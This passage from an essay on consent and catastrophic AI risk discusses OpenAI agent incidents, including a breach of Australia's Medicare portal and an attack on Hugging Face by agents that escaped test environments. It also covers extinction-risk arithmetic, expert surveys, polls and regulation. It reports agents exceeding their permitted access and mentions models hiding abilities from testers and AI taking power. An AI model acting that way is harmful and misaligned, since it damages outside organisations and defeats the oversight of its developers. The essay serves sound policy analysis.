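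METR's outside investigation of OpenAI had limits. Three investigators spent six days at the company. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of computing credits for its experiments. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, and the scope excluded OpenAI's response and planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR says it stands by its conclusions and that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to them. But it admits that some of its judgement calls took into account the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

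That worry is reasonable when investigators need an invitation. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted companies to give investigators the kind of access the NTSB has, or the law to require it after serious incidents. The NTSB could investigate the crash in Tempe without Uber's permission. METR has also called for independent investigations of root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These would cover the training that may have encouraged the behaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would work. Anthropic and AISI both announced plans for METR to review their incidents.

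### The Medicare portal

Another case shows how much outsiders depend on a developer's willingness to tell them about an incident. In June an OpenAI agent gathering data on public health in Australia entered a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and obtained some files that were not public. OpenAI's own review found that the agent had not reached patient records, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

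OpenAI had noted the breach internally by 12 August, according to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 10 September, it told the agency that runs the portal in an email to a public inbox. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand the facts first but "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". He also agreed that without the email the agency might never have discovered the breach, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

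Later that month the inquiry recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also called for Australian security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of companies training them in the country (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)).

The Australian government ran its own review and on 10 November accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but it did not publish the findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Ministers also plan mandatory safety standards and a regulator that can test models and impose penalties. They are considering a new offence of failing to prevent an AI system from doing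 harm. The legislation is due in 2027.

None of this is likely to affect OpenAI's liability for the June breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current Australian law and the company is not expected to face consequences. That conclusion is largely untested. The federal police told the inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The prime minister called the breach minor.

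OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's own review of the attack and gave it access to models for cyber defence. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. OpenAI also apologised publicly to Australians. Hugging Face's staff had worked around the clock against an attacker they could not identify, and only Hugging Face could say whether the help it received amounts to full compensation in Nozick's sense.

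### A say beforehand

Most of these remedies take effect after an agent has reached someone. With mandatory reporting, the Medicare agency would have learned of its breach sooner, and victims can learn from an independent investigation why an attack happened. Penalties may make developers more careful, although Australia expects to partly protect companies that report promptly. That protection may be a sensible way to learn about breaches that the victims would otherwise miss, but it may also make it less likely that the outsiders who are notified will see anyone punished.

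Australia's plans for standards and early access to models would apply before an incident and let the government influence how companies test and train AI, so they come closest to what Cambridge did in 1977. As in Cambridge, though, outsiders would have no vote, even though AI agents can reach computers in any country.

For some tests, AI developers can ask organisations directly for consent. Companies already hire people to attack their systems under contracts that specify which machines the testers may touch, and a developer could look for volunteers in the same way. A volunteer company could consent only for its own systems, however, and would still have to protect its customers. Asking for consent also does not solve the problem of agents escaping a test environment, because the developer usually cannot know in advance whom an agent will reach.

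Hugging Face was a partial exception. In May, two months before the attack, agents in OpenAI's training runs had already used the exposed credentials of Hugging Face users. If OpenAI had noticed and told Hugging Face, Hugging Face could have strengthened its defences and asked OpenAI to stop, though it still would not have consented to anything.

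## Building and releasing frontier AI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face cost people money and deprived them of sleep, but nobody died. Some AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies fear that if a company later builds a machine far more capable than people before anyone knows how to control it, the machine might take power from humans and kill everyone. Companies are still competing to build the most capable models, known as frontier AI. If the fear is justified, they are exposing the whole world to a risk that they have asked hardly anyone to accept.

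### The taxi driver and the developer

Häggström, the mathematician who compared AI development with the Trinity test, asks you to imagine riding in a taxi with your two closest relatives. A bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, but you work out that there is a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so you would refuse. Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release GPT-5.

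Häggström points out three differences between the driver's decision and Altman's. First, nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe. Second, much more is at stake, since the model could do far more good than saving five minutes but could also kill eight billion people, rather than four people. Third, the driver asks his passengers, while Altman has asked few if any of the people he might endanger. Häggström thinks each difference gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. The third difference supports this most clearly. The first is a reason for caution, but the true probability might also be far below 1 per cent.

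OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no such catastrophe followed. The release could still have been reckless, just as a driver who avoids a crash was still reckless if the odds were as bad as he believed.

Häggström concludes that informed consent does not fit engineering projects that affect a whole society. He argues that requiring Altman to get it from everyone alive would give each person a veto, the same difficulty Hansson raised about dams and factories.

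Häggström still thinks the companies should give the public a say. Even if nobody dies, advanced AI would probably disrupt every part of the labour market and change how people live, and he considers it unjust to impose this without clear democratic consent. Voters could give that consent only if they were well informed about AI risk and it was central to election campaigns. In 2025, he thought neither condition was met.

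### Eight thousand expected deaths

Suppose that releasing a model had only a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The expected number of deaths would be

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000

which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. The American rules for rocket launches would allow the risk to each individual, which is exactly one in a million. But they also limit expected casualties among the public to 0.0001 per launch, and 8,000 is 80 million times that. To satisfy both limits, the model's chance of causing extinction would have to be below about 1 in 80 trillion.

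Häggström does not treat the 8,000 deaths as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can produce absurd results. Crossing a street might conceivably start a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. The results become stranger if we count people who would never be born. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that Earth could have 10^16 future inhabitants, so a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would mean an expected loss of 10 billion lives. With his larger estimates, which include people in other galaxies, even a risk of 1 in 10^30 would mean an expected loss of trillions of lives, so anyone who took these calculations literally could never cross a street.

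Häggström asks developers to show convincingly, before they release a model, that its risk is small. It seems fair to ask this of them, since they know the most about the model and profit from it. But he sets no exact limit, so somebody still has to decide what counts as small.

### The Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was working on AI safety at OpenAI when he wrote the 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?* In it, he defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe she would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He admitted that his own might be as high as 2 per cent.

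A Faust parameter is the ratio b/L from the discussion of Trinity, the benefit of success divided by the badness of the catastrophe. Compton's was three in a million, if Pearl Buck quoted him correctly. Aaronson's is 2 per cent, more than 6,000 times higher, though he was imagining a much larger reward. With eight billion people alive, a 2 per cent risk of killing everyone means 160 million expected deaths. Aaronson presents the figure as the risk he himself would accept, and it gives him no authority to decide for someone who would accept none.

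People who agree on the limit can still disagree about what it permits. One of Aaronson's readers replied that nobody could reasonably put the chance of doom below 30 per cent, so anyone with a 2 per cent limit should oppose the technology.

Häggström describes the parameter more broadly, as the risk of extinction a person would accept from continued AI development, and warns against applying it to one release at a time. If 2 per cent is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable again for GPT-6, and for each new model from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The chance that humanity survives n releases is then

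0.98^n

which is about 0.50 after 34 releases and 0.49 after 35. The table gives the chance of survival for some smaller risks as well.

| Risk per release | After 10 releases | After 35 releases | After 100 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 49% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 1 in a million | 99.999% | 99.997% | 99.99% |

These figures are correct only if the releases are independent, so that each carries the same risk however the earlier ones turned out, which is probably false. If a new model closely resembles one that millions of people have used safely, it may add very little risk. In the extreme case, whether any release causes the harm depends on a single unknown fact about how companies train their models, and the total risk stays at 2 per cent however many they release. But the risk could also grow with each release, because later models are more capable.

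Aaronson gives another reason to doubt the assumption in a later post, *AI safety*. He suggests that people could presumably recognise a slightly dangerous AI before it was too late, unless the danger appeared very suddenly between versions. If so, developers could stop well before the 35th release. But they would have to act on the warning, and in July 2026 OpenAI resumed its tests after agents had already got onto the internet against its rules.

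A person who accepts a risk of at most 2 per cent should therefore treat that limit as a budget for the whole development of AI. If the budget is divided equally among 35 releases, each can carry a risk of about 0.06 per cent. The companies would also have to share the budget, and nobody currently has the authority to divide it among them.

### How large the risk is

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent survey of experts. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, and experts judged severity only for those they knew about, so between 34 and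 163 people rated each one. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as usual, and once assuming that they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic precautions |
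|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| AI pursuing the wrong goals | about 17% | 9% |

For 18 of the 24 risks, the average estimate was at least 10 per cent if nothing changed. With precautions, the average for every risk was still above 5 per cent.

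These figures cannot replace the 2 per cent in Häggström's calculation, because "catastrophic" included outcomes much milder than extinction. The term covered any event that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to democracy or privacy.

Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. They cite forecasting tournaments whose estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, though these used a stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

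Critics of Häggström, who puts the danger well above 10 per cent, can therefore reply that it is far smaller than he thinks. This is the most important reply to him, because nobody would need to consent to a negligible risk of extinction. But the forecasters' numbers are not negligible. A 0.01 per cent chance of 800 million deaths is 80,000 expected deaths, and a 0.35 per cent chance is 2.8 million.

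Bethe had a calculation showing that the atomic bomb fell short of igniting the atmosphere by a factor of more than a million. Ruling out the risk from AI would require similar confidence, but no comparable calculation exists. Developers test their models before release, but Häggström objects that testers cannot try every situation a model will encounter, and that a sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities from them.

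In 2023 Aaronson wrote that, as far as he knew, ChatGPT had killed nobody. He asked whether wonder and curiosity should outweigh fear until the harm from ChatGPT reached perhaps 0.001 per cent of what people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. This comparison is a sensible answer to someone who wants to ban chatbots over minor harms such as rudeness, but it is little help in judging the risk of extinction, because the death toll would be zero until the catastrophe happened.

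### Who has accepted the risk

Defenders of the companies might still say that the right people have accepted the danger, most likely the companies' employees, leaders and users.

Employees of frontier AI companies understand the technology better than almost anyone, and many are very well paid. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, writes that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic will soon be worth at least ten million dollars, and that some will be billionaires. If high wages are ever evidence that workers have accepted a risk, they should be evidence of it for these employees.

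But extinction differs from the dangers of other jobs because resigning does not reduce an employee's own exposure to it. A technician who left Bedson's laboratory got away from the smallpox, but an engineer who leaves OpenAI will still die if AI causes human extinction. An engineer's decision to stay is therefore little evidence of whether she accepts the risk. She may think it is zero, want the money before it is too late, or hope to make the technology safer from the inside.

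Many employees of the leading AI companies have publicly asked for a way to reduce the danger. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face attack, they published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they warned that companies are close to automating AI research, and that models could then improve faster than people can understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace, but did not call for a pause.

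*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day, shows 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed. Of the signatories, 267 signed anonymously, which suggests that some did not feel free to speak openly. The signatories also disagree with one another. A Google researcher thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

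Even if every employee had sincerely accepted the risk, they could have waived only their own claims. If 20,000 people build frontier models, they make up one in every 400,000 people in danger.

The leaders of these companies would die in an extinction too, but Trinity showed why sharing a danger does not entitle anyone to impose it. AI raises two further doubts about the argument from shared danger. The first is that some people in the industry may not regard human extinction as a loss. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that some in the industry want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution. He did not say how many. People who hold this view would die too, but that is no reason to trust their judgement.

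The other doubt concerns disasters that leave survivors. The experts in the Delphi study rated the public and the users of AI as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. They rated developers as only moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly to lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation. They thought developers and governments had the most responsibility for preventing harm, and the public had little. Saeri and colleagues compare this with aviation and medicine, where passengers and patients also depend on other people's precautions. But in those industries, binding standards and liability give the people responsible a reason to be careful, and the experts worry that AI has few such rules.

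ChatGPT attracted 100 million users faster than any earlier product on the internet. This is some evidence that people find today's AI products helpful, but a person who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday has not agreed to the creation of a machine that could overpower her, and probably has not thought about it. She may also use the product because her employer expects it. A catastrophe caused by such a machine would also kill people who avoid AI altogether.

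Surveys show that people can like using AI and still distrust its development. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026 in which 50 per cent of Americans said AI was good for them personally and 57 per cent said it was bad for society, so at least 7 per cent said both. One woman interviewed for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) jokingly calls ChatGPT her boyfriend but wants both the government and the companies to regulate it.

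### Delay, rivals and earlier inventions

Stopping or slowing AI could also lead to deaths. Aaronson gives the example of nuclear power. Campaigners against it in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were protecting the world, but in his view they made reactors so expensive that countries burned more coal, oil and gas, which contributed to climate change. Similarly, people who fall ill during a pause in AI development might die of a disease that a more capable AI would have helped to cure, without having consented to the pause.

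An invented example shows how much depends on the numbers. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, so that a year's delay costs 600,000 lives. Suppose also that the extra year would let researchers remove the risk of extinction completely. The delay then saves more lives than it costs if the risk is above

600,000/8,000,000,000 = 0.000075

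or about 1 in 13,000. If the year would remove only a tenth of the risk, the threshold is about 1 in 1,300. On these assumptions someone who believed in a one-in-a-million risk should oppose the delay, while someone who believed in Aaronson's 2 per cent should support it. The cost of delay is therefore a good argument against a long pause to remove a tiny risk, but a poor one for hurrying when the risk is a few per cent.

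Developers also say that if they stopped, a less careful rival would go ahead. This can be a good argument for a single company. Imagine that three companies are racing and the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent. If the most careful company withdrew, the others might learn less about safety, and the chance might rise to 6 per cent. The careful company could then truthfully say that its work makes everyone safer. The same argument would explain how a chief executive can fear his own industry and still lead an AI company. According to Häggström, Amodei has put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent. If he expects rivals to create that danger anyway, he need not think the benefits of AI are worth it.

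However, the public still faces the 5 per cent, and each company may believe that it is the careful one. Häggström's account of the industry's history suggests that this has happened in practice. DeepMind's founders set out to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each new company could claim to be safer than the last, and each added a competitor to the race. Häggström compares this to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does.

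A company that uses this argument sincerely should want rules that bind both it and its rivals. The employees' statement takes that view, and Altman has moved some way towards it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying after the Hugging Face attack, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". Krueger told the Canadians that the companies' leaders are wrong to think nobody can stop the race. The race depends on huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, so governments could slow it by restricting both. States, including China, would have to cooperate. Häggström sees no reason to think Chinese leaders are keener than American ones to destroy the world.

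When people ask who gave OpenAI the right to release its models, Aaronson's last reply is to ask who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power, cars, radio and the internet. Nobody did, and most of us are glad to have these inventions. This is a good answer to the demand that everyone must consent to a new technology. But none of those inventions threatened to kill everyone, and legislators later regulated several of them heavily. Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent, and Aaronson himself observes that governments decided in the 1960s not to make their use normal, for example through the test ban treaty. He also asks what right anyone would have to take AI away from people who rely on it. A limit on building more powerful models could let people keep the ones they have.

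### What the public wants

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI risks, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific agreement that the work would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Because the statement requires public support as well as scientific agreement, proving the technology safe would not be enough to lift the prohibition. The statement does not explain how to measure public support or whose counts.

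The institute also commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent wanted development as quickly as possible. The press release for the statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the institute's president as saying that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The survey does not support that claim, because people who declined the fastest option may have had no firm view. The institute also had a position to defend when it commissioned the survey.

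Polls by other organisations found similar but less dramatic results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64 per cent held this view in an AP-NORC poll. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

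The question's wording makes a large difference. Quinnipiac found 73 per cent "concerned", but only 33 per cent of respondents to the ABC poll rated the risk of extinction as high. Views were more mixed a year earlier, when the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that the 2,519 adults it surveyed saw both risks and benefits.

There is less evidence from outside the United States. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* describes an online survey of 1,800 Russians in November 2026, in which about 60 per cent considered fears of losing control of AI justified and 31 per cent thought them exaggerated. Americans are about 4 per cent of the people in danger, so checking whether a demand for public support had been met would take many more surveys like this one.

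These results are good evidence that the American public has not accepted the present pace of development. They do not show that it would refuse every risk, because the polls rarely ask people to weigh a specific chance of disaster against specific benefits. Polls also do not decide anything, and people answering by telephone have only a few seconds to think, whereas the residents on the Cambridge review board heard 75 hours of evidence before they made up their minds.

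### Whether any law or accord authorises the risk

If not everyone can consent individually, a government might accept the risk for them. The Cambridge council had the power to refuse genetic research, heard both sides and then allowed it on conditions it could enforce. By December 2026, no government had made a comparable decision about the risk of extinction from AI.

The best-known American agreement is much weaker. In September 2026 President Trump and leading figures from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord which, Trump told reporters, would let the companies "self-police". Trump's signature carries some democratic authority because he was elected, but the accord is voluntary, and the people who create the risk promise to supervise themselves. In an Atlanta Journal-Constitution poll of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, nearly seven in ten, including 61 per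 cent of Republicans, thought the government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave the companies to regulate themselves.

State laws are more promising, because elected legislators passed them and states can enforce them. California's, which took effect in January 2026, makes large developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but does not require them to get permission before they release a model. The lawmakers behind the three strongest state laws seem to think such laws are not enough. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, they called on the companies to work together and wrote that coordinated efforts to pace AI development are "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe".

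The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and lets the European Commission restrict or recall a model. These powers make the Act the closest thing to a public decision about frontier AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that neither the Act nor the Council of Europe's treaty on AI directly confronts the risk of human extinction. That is a little harsh on the Act, but a developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and the Act sets no limit on how likely a catastrophe may be.

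A developer could answer that the law allows whatever it does not forbid. Steel argued similarly that researchers running medical trials already have the community's permission if they obey democratically made rules. His argument works only if legislators have considered the risk. Arizona did not examine Uber's cars before allowing the tests, so it hardly decided to accept the danger to Elaine Herzberg. Similarly, legislatures that have never debated how much extinction risk is tolerable have not accepted any.

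Druzin and colleagues argue that international law obliges states to regulate AI, because the right to life requires governments to protect people from serious threats, and the precautionary principle requires them to act before the science is certain. Lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires, so a court might well disagree. If the argument is right, a government that fails to regulate AI breaches its duty to the people at risk, and a company cannot treat that failure as permission.

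Häggström proposed letting elections decide. On 30 October 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of voters in a study opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But a voter has to choose one candidate based on the candidate's views on taxes, war, abortion and everything else, so even a clear victory for supporters of regulation would not reveal how much danger the public accepts.

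An American election also could not authorise the risk for people in other countries, who have no vote in it. In their statement, the employees at least ask for an international effort, but they do not say who would decide when to slow down.
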